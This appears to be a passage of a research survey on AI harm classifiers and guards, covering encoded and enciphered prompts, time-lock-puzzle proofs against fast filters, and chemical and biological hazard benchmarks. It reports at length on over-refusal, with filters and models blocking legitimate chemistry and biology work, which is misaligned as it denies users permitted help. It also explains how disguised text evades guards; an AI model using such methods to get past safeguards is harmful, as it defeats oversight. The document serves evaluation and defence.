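If a guard can't read an encoding, software can decode the text before the guard sees it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that guards based on language models were particularly weak on text disguised in this way, and added a layer that detects and reverses the disguise. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a fast classifier with a built-in decoder, flagged all 100 harmful prompts in one common encoding. Because the classifier was judging decoded text, the perfect score mainly shows that the decoder recognised the encoding. Such a decoder must already have the rule for an encoding, so it will not help with a newly invented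 one.

Developers can also train a guard on altered text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports its developers' own test of a small guard. The guard's F1 on harmful content was 0.946 on a set of plain prompts and 0.852 on a larger set that mixes plain and disguised text. On the larger set, it caught 88.5% of the harmful items and flagged 7.0% of the harmless ones. Because that set includes plain text, the drop on disguised text alone is probably bigger than these scores suggest. Training clearly helped, since the untrained base model missed 93% of the harmful requests in the larger set and the finished guard missed 11%.

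The filter in *Broken-Token* (2025) detects encoded text without interpreting it. A familiar English word often takes only one token, while scrambled text breaks into many short ones. The filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags text with a ratio below a threshold of just under three. On one simple encoding, it was right more than 99% of the time with each of four models' tokenisers. The check adds almost no computation because the model has to split the text into tokens anyway.

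This method deliberately blocks text without reading it. The ratio is the same whether the hidden text is a threat or a greeting, and text in languages that a tokeniser handles badly might be blocked too. The ratio would make more sense as a signal to decode the text or send it to a slower check than as a reason to refuse.

### When the underlying model can read the cipher

A separate guard may fail to decode a cipher that the chat model behind it can decode. In principle, a probe attached to the chat model avoids this mismatch. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, using probes on Llama 3.1 8B trained to detect harmful exchanges about chemical and biological weapons.

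On text in five ciphers that the model could not read, the probe's AUROC was about 60%, where 50% is chance. That is no better than the 65% that length alone achieved on the prompts used by Zhang and colleagues, although the data differ, so the comparison is rough. The researchers then trained the model to understand the ciphers, as a malicious customer with access to a fine-tuning service might do. They left the probe as it was. Its AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, close to the 99.90% it reached on plain text. (The main text gives 98.85% as the highest result, while the abstract describes the results as "over" that figure.)

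The finding makes sense because a chat model can only answer an enciphered request usefully if it has decoded the meaning, and by then the meaning is in its hidden states, where a probe can detect it. When the model can't decode the cipher, the probe can't detect the request's meaning, but the model can't answer it usefully either.

He and colleagues tested a fixed set of ciphers, and acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the probe might find ways to weaken its signal. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and its safety fellowship funded three of them. Anthropic uses activation classifiers in its products, so it has an interest in the result, and an independent repeat on a larger model would be valuable.

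### General judges and dedicated guards

A strong general-purpose model may read more encodings than a small guard can, which is one reason to use it as a judge. The most recent comparison provides only limited evidence on this. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that writes no text and returns probabilities for questions the developer sets, with five judge LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and two dedicated guards from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2.

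The researchers work at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory and mention no connection with TypeSafe AI. Their paper has no statement on funding or conflicts of interest. It doesn't read like marketing, because its results for the product are mixed, with more false alarms on ordinary requests than any of the other five judges.

The study took the harmful requests that each judge had flagged in plain English and counted how many that judge passed once they were encoded or translated. Each of the six judges passed between 8% and 14% of the Chinese translations, with overlapping margins of error. Across four encodings, Jev passed between 0% and 10%. These rates are low compared with the near-total failure of Llama Guard and WildGuard on ciphers, but the encodings and the questions put to the judges differed. Some of the changed decisions are also noise, because when the researchers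 sent the same plain requests again, the judge LLMs changed between 5% and 9% of their decisions and Jev changed 1%.

More seriously, the study reports no false positive rate on harmless encoded requests. A judge that flagged every encoded message would score perfectly on this test. The test excluded dedicated guards because they cannot answer the list of questions given to the other systems. The study directly compared judges with a dedicated guard, Llama Guard 3, on only one kind of encoded text. That comparison used phishing emails in a single surface encoding, so it provides little evidence about ciphers.

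In the first round of translations, the translating model silently refused 43% of the harmful requests. The judge LLMs seemed to pass 23% to 38% of the requests in that round and Jev only 8%, but the gap disappeared once the researchers had a complete set of translations. Anyone who uses one AI system to prepare harmful test material for another needs to check that the output still contains the harmful content.

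Most of the dedicated guards' results on ordinary text come from two tests, one for instructions planted in a tool's output and one for phishing emails.

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Planted instructions detected | Phishing emails detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 97% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 95% | 64% |
| Three GLM models | 81–89% | 9–12% | 98% | 77–81% |
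| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | not tested | 30% | 52% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 16% | no figure | 64% | not tested |

Llama Guard's 30% is partly a matter of policy, since its categories cover harmful content and not planted instructions. Policy doesn't explain Prompt Guard's result, because Meta built it to detect planted instructions, and Li and colleagues had already adjusted its threshold in its favour. Prompt Guard's 16% on harmful requests is less surprising, since it was built to detect attacks on a model, not harmful subjects. Adding one sentence about the purpose of a phishing email made Llama Guard miss 62% of the emails it had previously caught. Similar wording made Prompt Guard more likely to flag emails, so specialised training doesn't push all guards in the same direction.

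*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a broader comparison of 33 systems, and none of the three researchers works for a guard vendor. An earlier study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), had concluded that general models consistently beat specialised commercial products. The newer results are more even. The best dedicated guard detected 94.9% of harmful plain requests and the best general model 93.5%. The difference was not significant, and the guard was faster.

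General models did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards. The test included harmless requests written in the same forms. The dedicated jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of these harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard, which had the highest detection rate at 95.3%, flagged 81.9% of them. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the dedicated detectors react to the form of an attack more than to its intent. A company therefore can't use such a detector to determine whether the underlying content is dangerous, although for some applications it is reasonable to treat any request written like a jailbreak as suspicious and block it.

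The disguises in this test include encodings, role-play and other framings, so the figures cover more than encoded text. These results don't contradict the finding that Llama Guard and WildGuard rarely blocked text just for looking encoded, since those two are content guards, not jailbreak detectors.

Newer general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless disguised prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate changed little (77.7% and 76.6%). If this pattern holds, using newer models as judges will reduce false alarms sooner than it improves detection.

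### Mathematical notation

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (2024) found that chat models' safety training was weaker on requests restated symbolically. Almost no one has studied whether harm classifiers have the same weakness. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita also tested chat models in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026). They found that adding mathematical symbols around an intact request made little difference on average, and they suggested classifiers for mathematical content only as an idea to try.

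The same three researchers worked on *Unread or Unenforced?*, but none of its 19 encodings is mathematical, and neither are any of the attacks in the comparison of Jev with other judges. The closest thing to a classifier result is a remark, without a count, that OpenAI's service rejected some biology-related prompts before they reached GPT-5. Success rates against chat models can't be used as miss rates for guards, because a guard and a chat model can each stop requests that the other would allow.

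Mathematics also raises a problem that ciphers don't. A cipher has one correct decoding, but a formula often has no fixed subject. Take the equation for exponential growth:

N(t) = N₀ · e^(kt)

The same formula can describe savings in a bank, bacteria in a dish or neutrons in a reactor, depending on what its variables stand for. A classifier can't judge harm from the formula alone, but it often can if the text also defines the variables. The hard cases are in between, where the symbols and a few hints together identify a dangerous subject. Nobody seems to have measured how well classifiers handle these cases.

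### A theoretical limit on fast filters

Better training might close many of these gaps, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter can work, however well its developers train it. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. A sender can create such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a long computation. The classic version asks for this number:

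x^(2^t) mod N

This means squaring x, squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't speed this up.

In the proof, a time-lock puzzle conceals a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model runs for long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, while the filter has to decide before it could finish. For every filter that is much faster than the model, the theorem then gives:

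P(filter flags a prompt with a hidden instruction) ≈ P(filter flags an ordinary prompt)

The filter therefore flags these prompts about as often as it flags harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 50%. No filter that fast can distinguish these prompts from harmless ones, so refusing everything that looks encoded would not solve the problem.

The theorem rests on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter must be much faster than the model and have no access to its internal workings. Ordinary prompts must be varied enough to hide something in. Most importantly, the theorem proves only that some model has this weakness, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and concede that its behaviour may be contrived.

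Two further theorems cover slower and more powerful filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key. Another theorem, about filters that check a model's answers, shows that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof constructs both the model and the standard of harm, so it applies to cases where the harm in an answer is itself very hard to recognise, and doesn't rule out a filter that can spot a plain recipe for a bomb.

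Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, and this one has already come closer to doing so. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fairoze and colleagues (2026) started from an impossibility result of this type and built prompts that defeated four production systems and 14 open guards. Guards in ordinary use are much smaller than the models they protect, so the assumption about speed is realistic.

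The assumption about internal access is the easiest for a developer to avoid. A company that runs its own model can attach a probe that reads the hidden states after the model has deciphered the text. The theorem does not rule this out, and the cipher experiments by He and colleagues show it working in a simple case. The main theorem also does not cover a judge as powerful as the model, but such a judge is expensive, and someone has to make sure it can be trusted. A company that buys access to another firm's model usually cannot see the hidden states, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or pay for an equally powerful judge.

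## Molecules written as strings: list lookup and structural judgement

SMILES is also an encoding, but its rules are public and free software can decode any valid string. The difficulty comes after decoding, because a complete map of a molecule's atoms doesn't show whether the substance is dangerous or whether the person asking about it means harm.

### One molecule, several strings

SMILES writes atoms as letters, such as C for carbon and O for oxygen, and usually leaves out hydrogens because software can work out how many are needed. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. Its string can start at the carbon end (CCO), at the oxygen end (OCC) or in the middle, with parentheses around the branch (C(C)O).

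A filter that searched for "CCO" would miss the second and third versions. It would also flag CCOC(C)=O, which is ethyl acetate, a solvent in nail varnish remover. Ignoring the order of the letters would not help, because dimethyl ether has the same letters as ethanol.

Chemistry software converts the different strings for the same molecule to one standard form. It reads each string as a diagram of atoms and bonds, ranks the atoms by a fixed rule, and writes them out in that order.

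| String | Identical to "CCO"? | Standard form | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCO | Yes | CCO | Ethanol |
| OCC | No | CCO | Ethanol |
| C(C)O | No | CCO | Ethanol |
| COC | No | COC | Dimethyl ether |

Programs differ in their ranking rules, so the same program has to process both the query and the list. PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, provides a single SMILES string for each compound, and *ChEmREF* (2025), a test of language models for chemical emergencies, used those strings unchanged. Databases can also translate between SMILES and other identifiers, such as common names and CAS registry numbers (catalogue numbers for substances).

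Language models used to be very bad at reading SMILES. In *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o gave the correct chemical formula for 4 of 50 molecules, and for all 50 when it had conversion software. Newer models read structures far better. In *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting counted the rings correctly in all 100 molecules and calculated 99 of 100 molecular weights to within 1%.

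Conversion software still needs the right input. In one case that Yu and colleagues analysed, the agent typed the label "SMILES:" in front of the string. A prediction tool and the converter both rejected the input as invalid, so the agent queried a language model instead and gave a wrong answer. A safety system that falls back on a guess should at least record that the lookup failed.

### Three ways to check a molecule

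Once software has identified a molecule, a system can look it up in a regulator's list, predict its toxicity from its structure, or ask a language model for a judgement, and each check provides different information.

| Check | What it can recognise | What it cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|
| List lookup | A listed substance, under any identifier that the software can translate | A dangerous substance that nobody has listed, or the purpose of a request |
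| Toxicity prediction | An unlisted molecule that resembles known toxic ones | A new way of being toxic, legal status, or the purpose of a request |
| Language model's judgement | A purpose that the conversation states or implies | Danger in a molecule that the model cannot connect with what it knows |

An early system, ChemCrow, combined the first and third. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) described it in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. It gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools for planning and running chemistry. One tool checked a compound's CAS number against lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Australia Group, an export-control body. The check ran automatically whenever a user asked how to make a compound, and a match stopped the work.

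A second tool checked whether PubChem recorded the substance as explosive. A third used a language model to summarise PubChem's safety data, and allowed the model to fill gaps from its own knowledge if the summary noted this. The list check gives the same answer every time and is easy to audit, but when the database has no entry, the summary is only as reliable as the model. Bran and colleagues show examples of the tools working but give no recall or false positive rate for any of them.

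In the ChemCrow study, GPT-4 was an unreliable judge of chemistry. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 without tools, but GPT-4, acting as the grader, preferred the answers without tools, mostly because they were fluent and looked complete. The researchers concluded that a model that doesn't know enough to answer a question doesn't know enough to grade the answer either. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the reasoning applies to any judge LLM faced with a compound it doesn't know. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, argues that safety can't depend on one generative model approving another, and recommends separate controls such as restrictions on which chemicals an automated laboratory holds.

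### Hazardous does not mean open to misuse

Yu and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's two tools gave conflicting results about a prescription medicine. The question, from an existing benchmark, gave the medicine as a SMILES string and asked whether it was a hazardous substance with documented toxicity. A toxicity predictor estimated a 7.85% probability that it was toxic. PubChem's entry listed several official hazard warnings, including that the substance can be fatal if swallowed. The agent relied on PubChem and answered yes, but the benchmark's answer was no.

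Both tools may have been correct by their own standards. Hazard warnings describe what a pure chemical could do to people who handle it, and many useful medicines are dangerous at doses far above those prescribed. The predictor was trained on a dataset that labels medicines differently. Neither tool measures whether somebody could or would use the substance to hurt people.

A harm classifier that blocked every compound with a hazard warning would be nearly useless to chemists. One research database contains 42,275 entries for the European Chemicals Agency's hazardous compounds alone. A list of chemical weapons is a much better guide to misuse because governments compiled it with misuse in mind, though even a listed substance can come up in a history lesson or a question about protective equipment.

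Toxicity screening and moderation also need different thresholds, because the relative harm of misses and false alarms differs between them. *Exposing Critical Safety Failures*, which evaluated Llama models as toxicity screeners, penalised a missed hazard five times as heavily as a false alarm. For Gemini's probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms more heavily than misses. Both choices are defensible, since a laboratory can retest a harmless compound that was flagged, while the operator of a chatbot with millions of users can't investigate every false alarm.

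### MolSafeEval: judging a new molecule by its relatives

A list can't contain a molecule that a computer has just designed. *MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this problem by examining how many of the molecules proposed by 28 generative models, mostly as possible medicines, are likely to be toxic or otherwise hazardous. The task involves no malicious user, so the study tests a classifier of molecules rather than requests.

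Their reference database holds 83,925 compounds with known hazards or toxicity data. For each new molecule, software finds the most similar compounds in the database, using a measure called the Tanimoto coefficient:

T(A, B) = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of structural features in each molecule, and c is the number they share. If one molecule has 10 features, the other has 12 and they share 8, the coefficient is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or about 0.57. Identical sets of features give 1. A language model then receives the new molecule, along with the molecules most similar to it and their safety records, predicts the new molecule's risks and explains the prediction.

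Xu and colleagues tested the method on molecules with known safety labels. They sorted these into five groups so that molecules in different groups had different core structures, then predicted each group using only the other four as references. This is stricter than a random split, which could leave a near copy of a test molecule in the reference set. The table gives simple averages of their results. The last column shows the overlap between predicted and official hazard levels, where 1 is a perfect match.

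| Method | Accuracy over eight kinds of toxicity | Overlap over three kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 58% | 0.20 |
| o4-mini alone | 62% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 62% | 0.31 |
| 3MTox, a dedicated toxicity predictor | 79% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with references | 73% | 0.68 |
| o4-mini with references | 80% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with references | 80% | 0.73 |

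Language models working from a molecule's structure alone scored not far above the 50% that random guessing would get on a balanced test. Even the best ones matched a dedicated predictor only when they were also given reference molecules. The main advantages of adding a language model are that it explains its verdict and that its maintainers can update the database without retraining anything. The models tested are now fairly old, and newer ones might do better without references.

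Accuracy also doesn't show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. For toxicity to the lungs and airways, the method was 84.7% accurate with DeepSeek-V3, yet it labelled 93.6% of one generative model's molecules toxic. If its error rates were the same on generated molecules, it must catch at least 93.6% of the toxic ones. Its overall accuracy is lower, so it must wrongly flag more than 15% of the harmless ones. Some of the alarming totals for generative models are therefore probably too high.

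Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on known hazardous molecules may miss an entirely new toxic mechanism. Tools that screen biological sequences by comparing them with known ones have the same limitation. A list is more limited than Xu's method because it misses every new molecule.

### SafeMol: text and structure as two inputs

Some chemistry models accept a molecular graph, a machine-readable record of a molecule's atoms and bonds, as well as a text description. A separate component converts the graph into numbers that the language model processes alongside the text. Safety training on text may not cover information supplied through the graph.

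*SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tests this using 618 hazardous molecules collected from regulatory sources and earlier safety studies. The researchers used these molecules to write both harmful requests for laboratory procedures and legitimate requests, then added ordinary tasks about safe molecules. A model that refuses whenever it recognises a dangerous substance would do well on the harmful requests but would wrongly refuse the legitimate ones about hazardous molecules.

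They then trained two chemistry models to refuse only the harmful requests. The table shows the results before and after this training. A language model scored the results for the harmful requests.

| Model and input | Harmful requests attempted | Working procedure given | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Mol v2, text only | 50% → 0% | 38% → 0% | 0% → 16% |
| Omni-Mol v2, text and graph | 92% → 2% | 66% → 0% | 0% → 11% |
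| ReactXT, text only | 83% → 9% | 27% → 6% | 1% → 38% |
| ReactXT, text and graph | 46% → 12% | 0% → 2% | 0% → 35% |

Before training, adding the graph made Omni-Mol much more likely to comply. It made ReactXT less likely to comply, but ReactXT also did far worse on ordinary tasks with a graph, so the drop probably reflects a general loss of ability rather than recognition of danger. After training, Omni-Mol refused only 1% of the legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, which suggests that it had learned to respond to the purpose of a request as well as the molecule. Training also made both models refuse more harmless work, and the increase was severe for ReactXT.

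Training on text alone cut the share of harmful requests Omni-Mol attempted to 13% when it received only text, but the share was 94% when it also received the graph, slightly above the 92% before any training. Training on graphs alone protected both inputs, but the model then refused 75% of ordinary tasks given as text.

The full method also brings the internal representations of text and graph closer together and adds two small classifiers. One predicts whether the molecule is hazardous, and the other predicts whether the request seeks a practical procedure. Simple safety training on both inputs, without these additions, stopped harmful answers just as well. The additions mostly reduced unnecessary refusals, by only a few points on a test set of 322 items.

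These results describe a chat model's refusals. The two small classifiers are the closest thing in the study to a harm classifier, but the main results show only how they change the model's answers, not how often their predictions are right. A developer therefore can't apply a recall or false positive rate from *SafeMol* to a guard.

### The same compound by name and by structure

No public test appears to have compared how guard models classify the same dangerous compounds when given by name and when given by structure. The nearest evidence comes from chat models.

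Wang, Tyrin and Boiko of onepot AI, which is building an automated chemistry laboratory, asked 11 models how to make 282 compounds. Of these, 50 were harmless, and the rest ranged from substances banned in sport to chemical weapons. They gave each compound as a common name, a SMILES string, a CAS number (which one compound lacked) and an InChI string, another structural notation. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models, at the highest reasoning setting where they had one. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four notations.

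| Model | Harmless compounds refused | Controlled or hazardous compounds refused | Range across notations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 94% | 90–97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 85% | 81–90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 64% | 53–86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 63% | 56–72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 33% | 29–37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

Notation changed the refusal rate by 33 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but by less than 10 for several other models, and no notation was consistently the safest or the riskiest. Refusal rates differed much more between models than between notations. Some of the answered requests may have been acceptable, since the second group includes ordinary prescription drugs and substances that only athletes have to avoid.

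Two features of the test limit what it shows about classifiers. First, it measures whole products, and some providers run separate chemistry safeguards alongside the model, so a refusal may come from either. Second, the refusal rates exclude cases where the model failed to identify the compound or misidentified it. That is reasonable for a chat model, which can't give useful instructions for a substance it hasn't identified. But those cases would matter most for a guard, because a guard that fails to identify a compound may pass the request to a stronger model that can identify it.

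The researchers also tested 201 designer drugs, most of them chemical relatives of controlled substances, given only as SMILES. GPT-5.5 refused an average of about 69% across the eight classes related to controlled substances, compared with 97% of legally controlled drugs across the four notations. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko suggest that the model mostly recognises known molecules and does less to assess unfamiliar ones. The comparison supports this, although the legal status of a new relative is often less clear, so some of the model's answers may not have been mistakes.

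*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how substances smell. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer about one weapons ingredient when given its name, but answered correctly when given its SMILES string. It refused to answer about another dangerous compound in either form. Two compounds are too few to estimate a rate, and the question was harmless, so the refusal was arguably the error.

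One possible explanation is that models store facts about a substance under its name. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested seven open models on 896 approved medicines. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what a medicine treats in 39.1% of cases when given the name and 1.2% when given the SMILES string. When the question was whether the molecule contains a benzene ring (a common ring of six carbons), accuracy was higher with the SMILES string (90.4%) than with the name (65.5%).

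The models often failed even when they could name the molecule. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model trained for chemistry, produced the correct name from the SMILES string for 62 medicines. It correctly gave the use of 40.3% of them when the question contained the name, but only 3.2% when it contained the string. Copying part of the model's internal state from the name question into the string question restored the missing answers, so the model contained the information but did not retrieve it from the string.

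This matters for guards because Meta built Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1 8B. If the guard has the same weakness, it could recognise a dangerous substance by name but not by its written structure. Nobody has shown this, and recognising what a medicine treats is a different task from recognising that a poison is dangerous. A judge LLM could have the same problem. Under the prompt that He and colleagues published for detecting chemical weapons, the judge should answer "no" if a conversation involves no toxic chemicals, so it needs to be able to tell which chemicals are toxic.

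When Saadi and Wang added the correct name next to the SMILES string, six models recovered between 92% and 99% of the accuracy they had lost. A guard could use software to convert each structure to its standard form and look up its name and regulatory status before judging the request. SciGuard, a safeguard for chemistry models that Nanowerk (2025) describes, similarly checks safety databases and regulations as well as the user's intent. The lookup would still find nothing for a molecule that has no database entry, so the guard would have to compare it with known related molecules.

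## Hazards inside biological sequence files: BioSecBench-Refusal

Software can often convert a SMILES string to a name, but a sequence file is harder to identify. A FASTA file has a title line followed by hundreds or thousands of letters, from an alphabet of four for DNA or 20 for protein. Even a specialist can't tell by eye whether the letters come from baker's yeast or a dangerous virus. Like a comment in a program, the title may be false, because whoever made the file could have written anything. To identify the sequence, somebody has to compare it with sequences of known origin.

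BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark from July 2026, tests whether AI agents recognise such hazards before they agree to help. The company LatchBio built it with American Wetware. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks.

### Risky words and risky files

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes the benchmark's two sets of tasks. The 61 routine tasks are legitimate analyses adapted from published research, with wording full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The 46 red-team tasks are fictional. They resemble ordinary research and avoid obviously alarming words, but they conceal a hazard that an agent can find only by analysing the material, typically an attached data file. An agent should do the routine tasks and refuse the red-team ones.

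Unlike the two deletion scripts, which differ in a single line, the items in these two sets aren't closely matched. The harmless set has the more alarming wording, so a classifier that relied only on alarming words would do worse than random guessing. Such a classifier might still be useful in practice, because people who want help with something dangerous often say so. The benchmark tests cases where the wording is misleading, so its rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

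LatchBio has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *Latch Biosecurity* advertises adversarial testing of AI models and identity checks for the customers of gene-synthesis companies and AI labs. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who worked on the benchmark, describes his daily experience using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". The builders therefore had reasons to look for both missed hazards and needless refusals. Outsiders can check little of the work, because LatchBio has published only two example tasks and restricts access to the full set. Restricting access is normal for material about concealed biological hazards, but it means the labels depend on the judgement of the people who wrote them.

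### The filter refused more than the model did

LatchBio tested 16 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that lets a model open files and run tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most in both sets. Nearly every pairing refused legitimate work more often than concealed hazards.

Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused 4%. If both figures are shares of all routine tasks, the model refused about 7% of those that reached it.

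A filter at that stage may have little to judge except the wording. An agent usually opens a large file with software and sees only the parts it asks for, so the letters that reveal the hazard may never appear in the text the filter checks. Providers also revise these filters, as Anthropic has done with its biology classifier, so the July rates may already be out of date.

### What a correlation of 0.91 can show

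Pairings that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks. The correlation between the two rates was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. LatchBio concludes that the surface text of the request triggers both kinds of refusal.

General strictness would produce the same correlation. Suppose every model reacts to the same features of a task and the models differ only in how readily they refuse:

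routine refusal rate = a · s and red-team refusal rate = b · s

Here s is a model's strictness, and a and b depend on what the models react to. The correlation across models is then exactly 1, whatever the values of a and b. The table shows this for two imaginary families of models, one that reacts to alarming words and one that detects hazards in the files.

| Strictness | Reacts to words: routine / red-team | Reads the files: routine / red-team |
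|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% / 10% | 5% / 20% |
| Middling | 50% / 25% | 10% / 40% |
| Strict | 80% / 40% | 20% / 80% |

Both families have a correlation of 1, although the second performs far better. The 16 pairings are also not independent, since some use the same model with different harnesses and several probably share a provider's filter. A few clusters of strict and lenient systems could explain much of the 0.91 correlation.

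The gap between the two rates is better evidence for LatchBio's conclusion. A system that was merely strict, refusing tasks without regard to their content, would refuse both sets equally often. Most of the pairings refused the routine set more, which is what a reaction to wording would produce. The gap also widened as the biosafety level of the task rose from 1 to 3 on the four-level scale that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. (LatchBio had too few tasks at level 4 to draw a conclusion.)

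A filter's reaction to a named organism may be deliberate, however. A provider might block all detailed work on certain pathogens because it cannot verify who is asking, and its filter would then refuse much of the routine set. The test can't distinguish this policy from a filter that responds to words regardless of context.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) separates strictness from discrimination more cleanly. It has 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set share the same task but have different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous organism, and one from an organism in the most tightly controlled group. The three groups of prompts did not differ significantly in length. The table shows refusal rates for four of the 19 models, taken from the leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the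 benchmark.

| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless target refused | Most dangerous target refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 32% | 100% | 68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46% | 3% | 82% | 79 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 4% | 17% | 13 points |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 0% | 9% | 9 points |

Grok 4.20 separated the groups best, although it ranked seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter than earlier Opus versions, but it separated the groups much less well and was no better at detecting the dangerous targets.

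Each request names the dangerous target, so *RefusalBench* tests how models react to stated dangers but not hidden ones. Refusing is not always right even for the most dangerous group, because a protein that binds to a toxin could treat poisoning.

### An agent that looked in the files

A later BioSecBench-Refusal result weakens the idea that all refusals depend on the task's wording. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model tested to exceed 50% on both. LatchBio, which ran the test, found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the task and its files. In several cases, Grok's reasoning identified that a file's contents conflicted with the stated purpose of the work.

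This shows that an agent with ordinary tools can detect at least some of the concealed hazards. But Grok still missed about four in ten hazards and failed to complete about a third of the legitimate tasks, for a balanced accuracy of about 62%. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done worse on the same benchmark. xAI may have improved the model's general judgement between versions or tuned it towards tests of this type. Testing it on tasks that neither company had used before would help to determine which.

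### Asking the model to judge first

In a second version of the July test, LatchBio asked agents only to decide whether each task should be accepted. GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. With only 46 tasks, the improvement amounts to one to three more hazards caught.

The sample of real decisions was even smaller, because the providers' filters blocked many requests before they reached the model. The remaining tasks were not a random selection. If the filters respond to alarming words, mainly the most mildly worded tasks reached the model.

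In one pairing, GPT-5.5's own refusals of legitimate tasks also rose, from the 4% reported when it was asked to do the work to 20% when it was asked to judge. The filter again blocked 40%, bringing the total to 60%. The comparison is rough because the two conditions may have used different harnesses. But refusals rose by about 16 points on harmless work and by at most 7 on hazards, which looks more like added caution than better judgement. LatchBio describes its evidence on this point as preliminary.

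### Six guards on 73 of the problems

Providers' filters are hard to study from outside because several safeguards can produce the same refusal message. In August 2026, shortly after Mistral released its Shieldstral guard, LatchBio tested six open guards in isolation. The test used 33 of the red-team problems and 40 of the routine ones.

For *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio pasted the contents of each data file into the prompt. It ran each guard on each problem three times and took the majority verdict. Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accept a written policy, so LatchBio gave them one covering biological weapons and concealing the identity of a hazardous construct. The other four guards used their built-in categories.

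Llama Guard 4 caught 25 of the 33 threats (76%) but refused 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks (55%). Its overall accuracy follows from these counts:

(25 threats caught + 18 routine tasks accepted) / 73 = 43 / 73 = 58.9%

The post gives this as 58%. A guard that passed everything would get the 40 routine tasks right and score 54.8%, so Llama Guard 4 got three more problems right than such a guard would. The table compares Llama Guard 4 with three other guards. Its last two columns are calculated from LatchBio's figures for threats caught and legitimate work refused.

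| Guard | Threats caught | Legitimate work refused | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Shieldstral, at its most accurate threshold | 0% | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | 9% | 12% | 52% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | 51% | 48% |

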